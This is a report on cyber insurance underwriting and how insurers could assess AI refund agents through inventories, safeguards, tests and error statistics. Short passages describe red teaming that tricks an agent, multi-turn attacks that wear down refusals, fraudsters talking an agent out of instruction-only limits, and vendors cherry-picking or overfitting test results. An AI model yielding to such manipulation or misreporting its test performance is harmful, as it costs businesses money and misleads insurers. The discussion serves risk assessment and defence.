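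Total US cyber premiums also rose, reaching $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 total, according to figures that insurers reported to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body. These figures, published in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), exclude policies sold outside the ordinary state licensing system. Because prices rose so steeply, the growth in premiums does not mean that twice as many companies had cover.

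The questionnaires were suited to a different kind of loss, the data breach. State laws already required companies to report leaks of personal data, so insurers had some figures on them, and most early cyber policies were really data breach insurance. Asking how many card records a company holds makes sense if the main cost is notifying cardholders, but the answer is of little use in predicting whether an attacker could stop a factory for three weeks. That depends more on whether the factory has backups the attacker can't reach, and on how hard it is to log in from outside. Yet Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers asked about two-factor logins less often than about familiar tools like firewalls and antivirus software.

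Insurers reacted by asking for more detail. Jason Rebholz, then head of security at the insurer Corvus, told IT Brew that a company could once largely qualify for cover by answering yes to two questions, about antivirus software and firewalls. After the ransomware losses, medium-sized and large companies faced at least 25 to 50 detailed questions. The median questionnaire already had 26 questions before those losses, so the questions probably changed more in detail than in number.

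### *Travelers v International Control Services*

The insurer Travelers used one of these more detailed forms and still ended up in court over an answer about MFA. Its customer was International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with about 150 employees.

ICS applied to Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. It disclosed that it had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password, and said it had since improved its security. Travelers sold it a policy with a $1 million limit for a premium of $22,193, starting on 4 April. ICS suffered another ransomware attack on 25 May.

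Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, the system that filters traffic into a network. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) reproduces the questions and answers from the court papers. ICS gave its answers on an application form and in a separate signed attestation about its use of MFA.

| Document | Did ICS require MFA for this? | ICS's answer |
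|---|---|---|
| Application | Administrative or privileged access | Yes |
| Application | Remote access by employees and third parties | N/A |
| Attestation | All remote access to the network | Yes |
| Attestation | All administrators' access to servers and other devices | Yes |

The first answer shows how a form can mislead. If an administrator needed a second proof of identity to change the firewall's settings, then ICS did require MFA for some administrative access. The question did not specify whether it meant some or all such access, but Travelers took "yes" to mean all of it, including access to the servers.

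The attestation is harder to defend because it named servers explicitly. It also stated that the controls it listed were the minimum for getting a policy and that the person in charge of IT security should help to complete it. ICS's president signed it and confirmed that he had had that help. But ICS had answered "N/A" about remote access on one of the two documents and "yes" on the other, so an underwriter who compared them would have had a good reason to call ICS before selling the policy.

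Travelers asked a federal court in July to rescind the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) said the case might be one of the first of its kind. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, describes two possible defences for ICS. It points out that the application question never used the word "server", and suggests that a password together with a security badge for the server room would count as two proofs of identity. The badge argument seems weak, because the attestation covered administrators logging in remotely, who would not enter the server room.

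Taft's best argument is that ICS's president certified the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief. Illinois law normally lets an insurer void a policy over a false answer that materially affected its decision to take the risk, even if the customer answered honestly. But the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2003 that when an insurer's form uses "knowledge and belief" wording, the court must judge the answers by what the applicant actually knew and believed. Travelers might therefore have had to prove that the president knew the answers were wrong.

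The court never ruled on any of this. On 26 August 2022 the two sides filed a joint stipulation in which ICS agreed that the policy was void from the start and that it had no cover. The court put the agreement into effect by order four days later. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that each side paid its own costs and that the case was dismissed with prejudice, which means Travelers could not bring it again.

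Lawyers nevertheless often treat the case as a ruling. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*, Bortnick and Meer correctly explain that the parties agreed on the outcome, but then refer to "the Travelers decision". No judge found that ICS had lied or that its answers were false, so the case is weak authority on what an applicant's "yes" means. It does show that, three months after an attack, a company can be left with no cover under a policy it paid for.

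### Why insurers learned so little from breaches

Insurers could have improved their questionnaires by studying what went wrong at the companies that made claims. But lawyers control the investigation after a data breach, so insurers often have a much harder time finding out what failed than they do after a warehouse fire, when they usually learn whether the sprinklers worked.

An American company that discovers a cyberattack typically starts by calling a hotline. Pain and Romanosky, citing Woods and Böhme, explain that a law firm tends to run the hotline because this reduces the risk from later lawsuits. The lawyer then often chooses and hires the technical investigators. Legal privilege generally prevents opponents in a lawsuit from demanding a client's confidential communications with its lawyer, and a company that investigates through its lawyer hopes privilege will protect the findings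 too.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record or share which safeguards a company had in place, in case its customers use the information to sue. As a result, insurers can't always tell from their own claims which safeguards failed. They therefore can't check whether companies that answered "yes" to a question about a safeguard had fewer losses than those that answered "no".

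Insurers supply these lawyers and pay for much of the work. Incident response, which includes lawyers, investigators, public relations and notifying customers, makes up about 52% of what insurers spend on cyber claims, according to figures that Pain and Romanosky cite. Insurers also keep lists of approved investigation firms, which they often select on cost rather than skill. These firms may put speed ahead of finding the underlying cause.

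There is a reasonable case for the secrecy, because a company that expected every finding to reach the people suing it might investigate less thoroughly, and its insurer would have to pay if the lawsuit succeeded. But an insurer that benefits from secrecy in one claim loses information that would help it assess later applications. In the ICS case, Travelers did learn which safeguard was missing, and used the finding to get out of the policy. Customers who expect this have another reason to disclose as little as possible.

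### What improved

Insurers got better results when they stopped relying on companies' descriptions of their security alone and began refusing cover to those that lacked certain safeguards. By August 2022 most insurers required multi-factor authentication (MFA), according to Insurance Journal. Pain and Romanosky describe an airport that Allianz turned down partly because it did not use MFA for remote access and managed its backups poorly. Discounts are too small to pay for better security, but if an insurer refuses cover, a company that needs the insurance has to make the improvement whatever it costs.

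Companies do seem to have spent more on security as a result. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by Sophos, 76% had invested more in their defences to apply for cover. Both firms sell security products, so they have an interest in these results. A purchase also shows only that a company has a safeguard, as ICS had MFA, and not that the company uses it properly.

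Insurers also began to scan the systems that companies expose to the internet, such as login pages and open network ports, for known weaknesses. They can do this without the customer's help and repeat it during the year, whereas a questionnaire describes a company's security on a single day. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a weakness in Citrix software and told them how to fix it before attackers could use it.

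An outside scan may reveal an old version of a login system, but not whether the company has tested its backups or how it has arranged its cloud storage. It probably would not have shown whether ICS's internal servers required a second proof of identity. To find that out, an insurer would need an internal scan or a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. Bortnick and Meer recommend both and advise companies to keep evidence for what they tell their insurer. Customers are often less keen on these checks because they worry that the findings will raise their premium.

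Claims data has also become more useful. The cyber insurer Coalition found that in 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims, attackers got in through the victim's virtual private network, which employees use to connect from outside. In another 18%, they used remote desktop software. Underwriters can use figures like these to decide which logins to ask about and which to scan for.

But a single insurer sees only its own customers' claims. Large cyber insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data, and Trout and colleagues want the industry to build a similar shared database for AI incidents. Their other model is medicine's Closed Claims Project, which combined information from malpractice claims and turned it into advice for doctors. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will gather enough data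 on their own. They argue that governments should have started requiring companies to report cyber incidents twenty years earlier, and recommend starting sooner with AI.

There is still little evidence about which safeguards reduce claims. Pain and Romanosky write that companies with the safeguards insurers commonly recommend are much less likely to suffer a breach. In support, they describe a study by the broker Marsh, which found more narrowly that companies that regularly test their plans for responding to an attack are significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim.

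The reason isn't obvious, since a response plan is used only once an attack has begun. Companies that practise may contain attacks before they cost enough to claim for. Or perhaps companies that practise are also careful about everything else. An underwriter can use the result to pick customers in either case. But if the second explanation is right, making careless companies rehearse a plan would do little to reduce their claims.

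The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, judged that MFA could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because it leaves out companies that had MFA and were breached anyway, and those that lacked it and were not breached.

### What an AI form could repeat

An insurer would repeat Travelers' mistake if it asked the retailer, "Does a person review refunds?" Suppose the retailer's staff check every refund above $200 that the agent approves in web chat, but nobody checks the ones it approves by email. The retailer could honestly answer yes, and the insurer would probably believe that the safeguard covered all refunds.

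The person signing the form may also know less than ICS's president did. Dedman warns that the information for a cyber application can be spread across several departments, including IT, human resources and legal. For an AI agent, the vendor and the developer hold much of this information. If the retailer's finance director copies the vendor's assurances onto the form, the insurer gets a signature from someone who cannot check them.

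Competition could keep AI insurance forms short, as it did with cyber, and Testudo already advertises that it requires no invasive audits. Legal secrecy could also return. If the agent wrongly refused thousands of refunds, the retailer's lawyers would have the same reasons to keep the cause out of writing. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. That would help most if insurers agreed on it before the first large losses, while no one has a legal position to protect.

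The list of required safeguards would be harder to copy for AI. Almost any company can use MFA and keep backups, and few experts would object to either. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming. An insurer that required a particular safeguard now might choose the wrong one. Whether AI insurers will manage to reward safer customers at all is disputed.

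Disclosure failed partly because hackers change their methods when defences improve, so a good record last year may mean little this year. Fraudsters will also adapt to an AI refund agent, but many of the agent's mistakes will happen without an attacker. If it misreads the returns policy for one order in a thousand, it will probably keep doing so until someone changes the model, the instructions or the policy, and an insurer can use that error rate in the meantime.

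The retailer also has far more experience of its agent's mistakes than most companies have of serious breaches. A company may go ten years without a breach and still know very little about its chances of having one the next year. Cyber insurers asked about safeguards partly because their customers had few losses to report. With two million conversations a year, the retailer could check a random sample of refunds and give its insurer an error rate. For rare failures, such as a faulty update, the insurer would still have to ask about safeguards.

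## Describing the AI system, its use and its safeguards

The retailer can describe how it uses its refund agent without much help from the vendor or the developer. Its own records show how many refunds the agent approves, what the agent may do without permission and how often staff overrule it. These facts help an underwriter predict how often losses will happen and how large they could be, but insurers ask for only some of them.

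### What the retailer already knows

The basic document is an inventory of everything the company uses AI for. Underwriters can't price a use they don't know about, and different uses lead to claims under different policies. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for buyers, matches 20 kinds of AI incident to the policies likely to pay. For example, a recruitment tool that discriminates would probably lead to a claim under employment practices cover.

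A complete inventory could be very long. The specimen definition of AI in Hopkins's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would cover even a spam filter. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* suggests agreeing a definition with the insurer and attaching it to the application. The retailer could then describe in detail only the systems that deal with customers, move money or handle confidential data, and give the rest a line each.

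The volume of use determines how many chances the agent has to make a mistake. Insurers typically estimate volume from a company's size or revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. Two retailers might have the same revenue even though one's agent handles 20,000 conversations a year and the other's handles two million. At an error rate of one in 10,000 conversations, the first agent would make two mistakes a year and the second would make 200.

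It also matters whether the system advises or acts. If an agent only recommends a refund, an employee can still catch a mistake before the money leaves. An agent that pays refunds itself will probably cause more losses, and those losses may be harder to insure. Chubb points out that many crime policies do not cover a payment to the wrong person if the cause was a mistake rather than fraud.

The harm an agent can do is limited by the data and tools it can reach. Trout and colleagues cite as good practice a "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of the following: read input from people the company can't trust, see private data, and send messages outside the company or make important changes within it. The refund agent does all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. A fraudster who tricks it might therefore get both private data and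 money. An underwriter who knows this can ask what safeguards the company has against such fraud, such as a payment system that refunds only the original card.

An agent can repeat an error very quickly, so the size of a loss depends on who can stop it and when. As an illustration, suppose the retailer's agent pays 600,000 refunds a year, averaging $50, and a faulty update makes it pay each one twice. The retailer loses about $3,400 an hour. A manager who can stop payments within the hour keeps the loss below that amount. If the fault starts on Friday evening and the only person with access returns 60 hours later, on Monday morning, the loss is about $205,000.

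An insurer can better predict how many mistakes will get through if it knows which decisions staff review. It also needs to know who is responsible for AI risk. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information an underwriter can gather is about this person, including their powers, their record and whether they can explain the main safeguards.

The vendor's contract affects whether the insurer can recover money from the vendor after paying a claim. According to Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, most AI software providers significantly limit their liability. Professional indemnity policies, which cover negligent work, commonly exclude losses that the policyholder has given up the right to recover. A policyholder could therefore lose cover because of a clause in its vendor's standard terms.

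### What insurers ask

Some insurers still ask little or nothing about AI. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 38 questions for technology companies, such as the refund agent's vendor, and none mentions AI. The only mention of AI in At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026) is a box to tick if the company's technology addresses a need for "AI (Artificial Intelligence) generated content". A vendor whose agent pays refunds could reasonably leave that box empty.

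Philadelphia Indemnity asks two questions about AI on an application described by Law360. The applicant must estimate how much of its revenue comes from AI software or services, and disclose whether it uses generative AI to produce original content, for example in advertising. The retailer sells no AI, so it could truthfully answer "0%" to the first question and perhaps "no" to the second, without the insurer learning that an AI agent approves $30 million of refunds a year.

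The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, an unbranded form for AI companies, includes a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant develops its own models, adapts other people's or relies on models that others host. Nearly every AI company could answer yes, so an insurer would learn almost nothing from the answer.

Other insurers ask much more. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette they were amazed by the number of AI questions on the firm's renewal form, which covered policies, risk plans and staff use of AI. CFO Brew's *AI risks bring new scrutiny to cyber insurance policies* quotes a broker who said cyber underwriters want a "good accounting" of a company's AI uses, their risks and any changes to its incident response plans. The broker Lockton found that some insurers now ask which AI tools a company has approved, who may use them and whether the tools are agentic. But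 many insurers seem satisfied with what companies already tell them, according to Lockton's *Spotlight*.

In Britain, the broker Selorm Kofi Domeh sees no consistent set of questions from insurers about AI (Sellers, *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*). Brokers therefore have to volunteer what they judge to be material.

Some lawyers and trade bodies have suggested questions that underwriters could ask, for example in the Lloyd's Market Association's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market*. The table compares these suggestions, and the questions that brokers describe, with the underwriting list that Trout and colleagues published in July 2026.

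| Fact | Suggested questions and brokers' accounts | Trout and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | Yes: Lloyd's Market Association, Browne Jacobson, Lockton | Partly: whether customers deal with the system, and how open-ended its task is |
| Model and version | No, though Lockton mentions approved tools | No, but they want developers to supply the version |
| Volume of use | No | No, but they want it for pricing |
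| Advises or acts | Partly: Lockton mentions agentic AI | Yes |
| Data and tools | Data only | Yes, including the agent's access permissions |
| Who can stop it | Partly: CFO Brew mentions incident plans | Partly: incident plans, and ways to return to an earlier version |
| Staff review | Yes: Hopkins, Lloyd's Market Association, Browne Jacobson | Yes, ideally with the share of decisions that staff overrule |
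| Who answers for the risk | Yes: Browne Jacobson | Yes, including the person's powers and record |

The gaps probably exist because much of this guidance is for insurers of lawyers, accountants and other professionals, whose staff use AI to draft work and then check it. Hopkins therefore suggests asking who checks the output and what qualifications they have. These questions suit a law firm, where the care taken by the signer matters more than the number of drafts. Nobody signs off on most refunds, so the insurer needs to know how many there are and who can stop the agent.

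These examples may not be typical, because questions that underwriters ask about AI by phone or email don't appear on public forms. Insurers that sell dedicated AI cover may also ask for more information.

The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire* is a better model for the inventory. It requires a list of all AI platforms, tools and models an organisation uses, with the purpose, vendor and licence type of each. One licence option is "Free / Open Source", which might prompt the retailer to check whether its staff use free chatbots.

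### Why the insurer needs the model's name

An underwriter assessing a single policy can use the model's name and version to find which published faults and test results apply. The name matters even more when the insurer considers all its policies together, because many customers may depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for models that businesses access through a programming interface.

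This concentration creates accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses for many insured companies at once. Suppose an insurer sells 300 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of a full loss in any year. The expected cost is $3 million a year, whether or not the losses are related. If they are independent, the insurer will have more than ten full losses in fewer than one year in a thousand. If they all come from a fault in one model that every policyholder uses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $300 million in the remaining year. The insurer could therefore price every policy correctly and still go bankrupt.

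Once the insurer knows which model each policyholder uses, it can add up its exposure. If 180 of the 300 policyholders use the same model, one fault in it could cost the insurer up to $180 million. The insurer can then buy reinsurance or sell fewer policies to users of that model. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because vendors add different instructions and safeguards to the same model. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly.

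Insurers already collect product names for other technology. At-Bay lists 17 virtual private network products for applicants to tick, though the question is optional. With answers like these, an insurer can find every affected customer as soon as someone discovers a weakness in a product. An AI form could collect model names in the same way. It should also record the vendor, since a bad instruction from a popular vendor could affect all its customers, whichever model the vendor uses. Each name needs its own box, or it may be left out when the broker and insurer summarise the application for the reinsurer.

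The retailer may not know which model its agent uses, because the vendor switches between several or refuses to say. Law360 recommends making a reasonable inquiry and then stating on the application what the company could not find out. It also recommends dating each answer, since an accurate one may soon be out of date.

The model's version could also matter in a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the developer's model. They acknowledge that without proper technical records, it is often impossible to tell these failures from faults in how someone set up the system. A retailer whose policy has this exclusion would want a log of which version handled each conversation.

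### Two descriptions of the same agent

Both descriptions below are true of the retailer's agent. The facts and figures are illustrative and cover the past twelve months.

| Item | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | "We use AI to improve customer service." | "One agent decides and pays refunds in web chat and by email. Some staff also paste complaints into a free chatbot that we have not approved." |
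| Model and vendor | "A leading language model." | "Vendor A's refund agent, release 4.2, which runs on version 3 of Developer B's model as of 1 November. Vendor A would not tell us whether it has a backup model." |
| Volume | "Moderate." | "Two million conversations. The agent approved 600,000 refunds worth $30 million and refused 150,000." |
| Advises or acts | "AI supports our team." | "The agent pays refunds of up to $500 by email without approval. In web chat, staff must approve anything above $200. Staff decide all refunds above $500." |
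| Data and tools | "Access is appropriate." | "The agent can read customers' messages and order histories and send refunds to the original card. It can't see full card numbers or change an address." |
| Who answers for the risk | "A committee oversees AI." | "The head of customer operations, who can suspend the agent without asking anyone. The contract limits Vendor A's liability to $150,000." |
| Known problems | "None of significance." | "The agent sometimes pays twice if the connection drops. We have found 85 cases, worth about $4,000. Vendor A has not fixed the fault." |

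The vague answers could describe almost any large retailer, so they give the underwriter no reason to charge this one a higher or lower premium. The useful answers include bad news, but UK law would probably require the retailer to disclose the double payments and the free chatbot anyway.

An insurer might not ask about the double payments. At-Bay, for example, asks only about past losses above $10,000, which would exclude them. A separate question about anything that could reasonably lead to a claim might reveal them, if the person filling in the form realised they could lead to one.

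The number of refusals is easy to overlook, but an underwriter who covers only claims by customers should care more about the 150,000 refusals than the 600,000 approvals. A wrongly paid refund costs the retailer money, while a customer who is wrongly refused one loses money and may sue.

### Safeguards an insurer can check

A statement about a safeguard is more useful if someone could check it against a record and find it wrong. The retailer might describe its safeguards in either of these ways (the figures are again illustrative).

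| Safeguard | Hard to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review | "We have human review." | "Staff reviewed 24,000 refunds in web chat, 4% of all those the agent approved, and overruled 720 of them. Nobody reviewed the 6,000 refunds above $200 that it approved by email." |
| Payment limit | "The agent has spending limits." | "The payment system blocks any refund from the agent above $500 or above the price of the order. It blocked 310." |
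| Off switch | "We can turn it off at any time." | "Three duty managers can stop payments between 8 am and 10 pm. This took 11 minutes in a drill in May. Overnight only Vendor A can do it, and the contract allows four hours." |
| Alerts | "We monitor the agent continuously." | "The duty manager gets an alert if hourly refunds or refusals are 30% above or below normal. There were nine alerts, two of them for real faults." |
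| Checks on updates | "We test every update." | "We ran 500 past cases through seven of the eight updates before release. Vendor A released the other as an emergency repair." |

The payment limit shows why the insurer needs to know how a safeguard works. A fraudster may be able to talk the agent out of the limit if it is only an instruction, but persuading the agent won't remove a limit that separate payment software enforces. Trout and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that guarantee a result from those that try to detect attacks, and think insurers should charge deployers less for cover if they use the first kind, which is stronger.

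An underwriter can also use numbers to spot an implausible claim without inspecting anything. Suppose the retailer has two reviewers, each working 240 days a year. To review 24,000 refunds, each must handle 50 a day, which is reasonable. If the retailer said they reviewed all 600,000, each would have to handle 1,250 a day, or one every 23 seconds for eight hours without a break.

Staff overrule 3% of the refunds they review, which could mean that the agent is usually right or that the reviewers approve almost everything without reading it. The retailer could find out which by secretly adding 200 refunds that staff ought to reject and counting how many they catch. Catching 190 would suggest that the agent is usually right, while catching 20 would show that the review is nearly useless, even though it makes the retailer's insurance application look better.

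Even a careful review of approvals would miss every customer whom the agent wrongly turned away. The retailer could report how many customers appealed a refusal to a member of staff and how often they won. Those figures would leave out people who gave up without appealing, so staff should also review a random sample of refusals.

The retailer should word its answers as records of what happened, because "staff review every web chat refund above $200" could sound like a promise about the coming year. An insurer may write such promises into the policy as warranties, and the customer can lose cover by breaking one. Chubb suggests that buyers ask their underwriter which controls against payment fraud it expects and whether it will treat them as warranties. The retailer should ask the same about its refund reviews, because it could break such a warranty if a reviewer is away and refunds go unchecked.

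## Reporting how the system behaves in tests

The retailer's records show how its refund agent behaved over the past year, but the vendor updated the agent eight times in that period. A test can measure the current version before it deals with any customers. How much an insurer learns from a test depends on the kind of test, and the scores developers advertise most are among the least useful for predicting losses.

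### What each kind of test measures

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments. An underwriter can use them to sort applicants roughly or to spot trends, but they are less useful for pricing cover for a particular agent.

A performance evaluation tests one system in conditions like those it will work in. The retailer could run its agent through 10,000 realistic conversations, using its real returns policy and invented orders, and count the wrong decisions to give the insurer an estimate of how often the agent fails. Trout and colleagues suggest relying on such estimates until insurers have enough claims to build actuarial tables, their usual record of how often losses occur. An evaluation also measures the retailer's own agent, whereas even a good table would average over many companies' systems.

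Red teaming is better at showing how much damage a failure could do than how often failures will happen. If testers trick the agent in 12 of 400 attempts, it won't necessarily fail with 3% of customers, because few customers try to trick it. The insurer should look at what the testers obtained, which might be a single $500 refund or another customer's order history. Trout and colleagues recommend attacks that continue over many messages, since a model that refuses a request at first often complies by the tenth attempt.

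In fault injection, also known as chaos testing, testers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the practice. The retailer's testers might cut the connection halfway through a refund, load last year's returns policy or make the order database return nothing. The agent might then pass the customer to a member of staff, or it might pay anyway. Cutting the connection would probably have revealed the double payments before any customer received one. These tests help an insurer judge how long a fault would last and how far it would spread.

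An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might make only one mistake in 10,000 ordinary conversations and still pay anyone who claims to be a store manager.

### What Gallagher Re found missing from benchmarks

If asked for test results, a vendor will probably offer benchmark scores, because the developer has already published them. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned insurers in June 2026 that such scores are "not designed to predict real-world loss" (report quoted in Risk & Insurance, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, 2026).

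Gallagher Re identified five gaps in benchmark tests. Benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour, so a model with a high score may still invent facts or decide similar cases differently. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike and so may share faults. The tests don't show whether many insured companies would suffer failures at the same time. And no fixed test can cover the effectively infinite range of requests that people can put to a working system.

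Many top scores are also so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one model from another. Gallagher Re's examples were about 95% on a science benchmark and 98% on a programming one. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. None of these scores would help an underwriter choose between two refund agents.

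A retailer can estimate its agent's error rate from a random sample of conversations, even though the range of possible requests is infinite, just as pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without asking everyone. But sampling fails against fraudsters, who search for the one request that works. Correlated failure is a harder problem, because no test of a single retailer's agent can reveal it. An insurer would have to give the same test to many customers' agents and see whether those built on the same model fail on the same cases.

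Gallagher Re was also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". That is too strong for a case like the retailer's, because the retailer can test its own agent even if outsiders have not examined the underlying model, although it would learn less about why the agent fails.

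Gallagher Re wants tests that use realistic requests and deliberate attacks, and measure how often a system invents facts and whether its decisions are stable. It also wants testers to repeat them as developers update their models, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). Pocock expects that, without better tests, insurers will treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That would steer more customers towards the same few models and increase accumulation risk.

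### Similar scores, different behaviour

Gallagher Re mentioned one benchmark as an improvement because it measures whether a model guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the test and describes it in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The questions are factual and cover subjects including law, health and business. A model gains points for a right answer and loses points for a wrong one, but isn't penalized for declining to answer.

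The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are questions it declined to answer or got only partly right. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table converts the results for three of these models into answers per 1,000 questions. The figures are approximate, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from its overall test score.

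| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The two scored 59 and 60 on the firm's general index of ability in November, so an underwriter who saw only those scores would think the models interchangeable.

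Newer models do not necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra in November. Google's rate also rose between Argon and Carbon, despite Carbon's greater knowledge.

These figures do not predict how often a refund agent will make mistakes. The benchmark tests a model's knowledge, while the agent can look up the returns policy and the customer's order. The firm also runs τ³-Banking, a benchmark closer to the agent's work, in which an agent has to search a large collection of documents and use several tools to resolve customers' banking problems. However, that benchmark uses a bank's rules, which differ from the retailer's.

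The differences suggest that the retailer should test how its agent responds to questions the returns policy doesn't cover. It could write 500 conversations about such questions, such as whether a customer can return half a gift set, and count how often the agent invents a rule, as Air Canada's chatbot did. An agent that guesses less will pass more customers to staff, so the retailer may have to spend more on wages.

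### How many errors a test result allows

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 10,000 conversations and finds four serious errors, which it defines as wrongly granting or refusing a refund of more than $50. At that rate of 0.04%, the agent would make 800 serious errors a year in two million conversations.

The retailer might easily have found two errors, or seven, if it had picked different conversations. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, here from about 0.011% to 0.102%. A test of this size would produce four errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the top of that range, and four or more only 2.5% of the time if it were at the bottom. The yearly total could therefore plausibly be anything from about 220 to 2,050 errors.

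A test that finds no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. An agent that makes serious errors in 0.03% of conversations, or 600 a year, has about a 5% chance (0.9997^10,000) of completing 10,000 test conversations without one. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors is three divided by the number of conversations tested.

| Test conversations | Errors found | Plausible true rate | Errors in two million conversations |
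|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | Up to 0.3% | Up to 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | Up to 0.03% | Up to 600 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.011% to 0.102% | 220 to 2,050 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 0.029% to 0.054% | 570 to 1,090 |

A vendor might advertise "no errors in 1,000 test conversations". That is weaker evidence than four errors in 10,000, although it sounds better. A system with that result could still make 6,000 errors a year, while the careless retailer in the earlier example of 300 retailers made 2,400.

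Small error counts also make it hard to tell whether an update has improved the agent. Suppose the next release makes two serious errors in 10,000 conversations instead of four. If the two releases were equally good, six errors would still split at least that unevenly about two-thirds of the time by chance. The retailer should report both results without claiming that the error rate has halved.

Testing cannot establish how often very rare failures occur. To show that a fault occurs less than once in a million conversations, the retailer would need about three million test conversations without an error, which is more than the agent handles in a year. The insurer has to rely instead on safeguards, red teaming and fault injection.

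### Why real conversations may go worse

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which conversations the retailer picked, not for any differences between the test and the agent's real work.

Test conversations are often simpler than real ones. Suppose 95% of the retailer's conversations are short, with an error rate of 0.02%, and the other 5% are long, with an error rate of 1%. The overall rate is then 0.069%, or 1,380 errors a year. If the testers wrote only short conversations, they would estimate 400. Testing more short conversations would make the retailer more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

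Testers can also make a test look larger than it is by repeating conversations. They might write 500 and run each one 20 times, for a total of 10,000. Repeats show whether the agent decides the same case consistently, but they add little information about cases that nobody wrote. In the worst case, a clean result would be no stronger evidence than one from 500 separate conversations, and it could not rule out an error rate of 0.6%, or 12,000 errors a year.

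Selective reporting can make an ordinary agent look excellent. If the agent's true error rate is 0.04%, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 9% chance of finding at most one error. A vendor that runs the test ten times with fresh conversations has a 62% chance of getting at least one result that good. If the vendor shows the retailer only the best result, the retailer may unknowingly pass a misleading figure to the insurer.

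The contamination that Gallagher Re worries about in benchmarks can also happen inside a single company. Suppose the vendor sees the four conversations that went wrong, adds an instruction for each and runs the same test again. The agent now makes no errors, but this shows only that it can handle those four cases. The retailer needs to test the agent on conversations the vendor hasn't seen.

Testing firms and developers use tests that models are unlikely to have seen before. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its Omniscience questions secret. It compared 86 models' scores on the public and secret questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there was little sign that models had learned the public ones. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra new security tests because the model's exposure to past software flaws might have affected its results on existing tests.

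An accurate result can also go out of date. In November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A test that the retailer ran at the start of a one-year policy might describe a model that the vendor replaced in the spring. The vendor can change the agent's behaviour just as much by rewriting its instructions. Trout and colleagues note that some standards already require quarterly technical evaluations.

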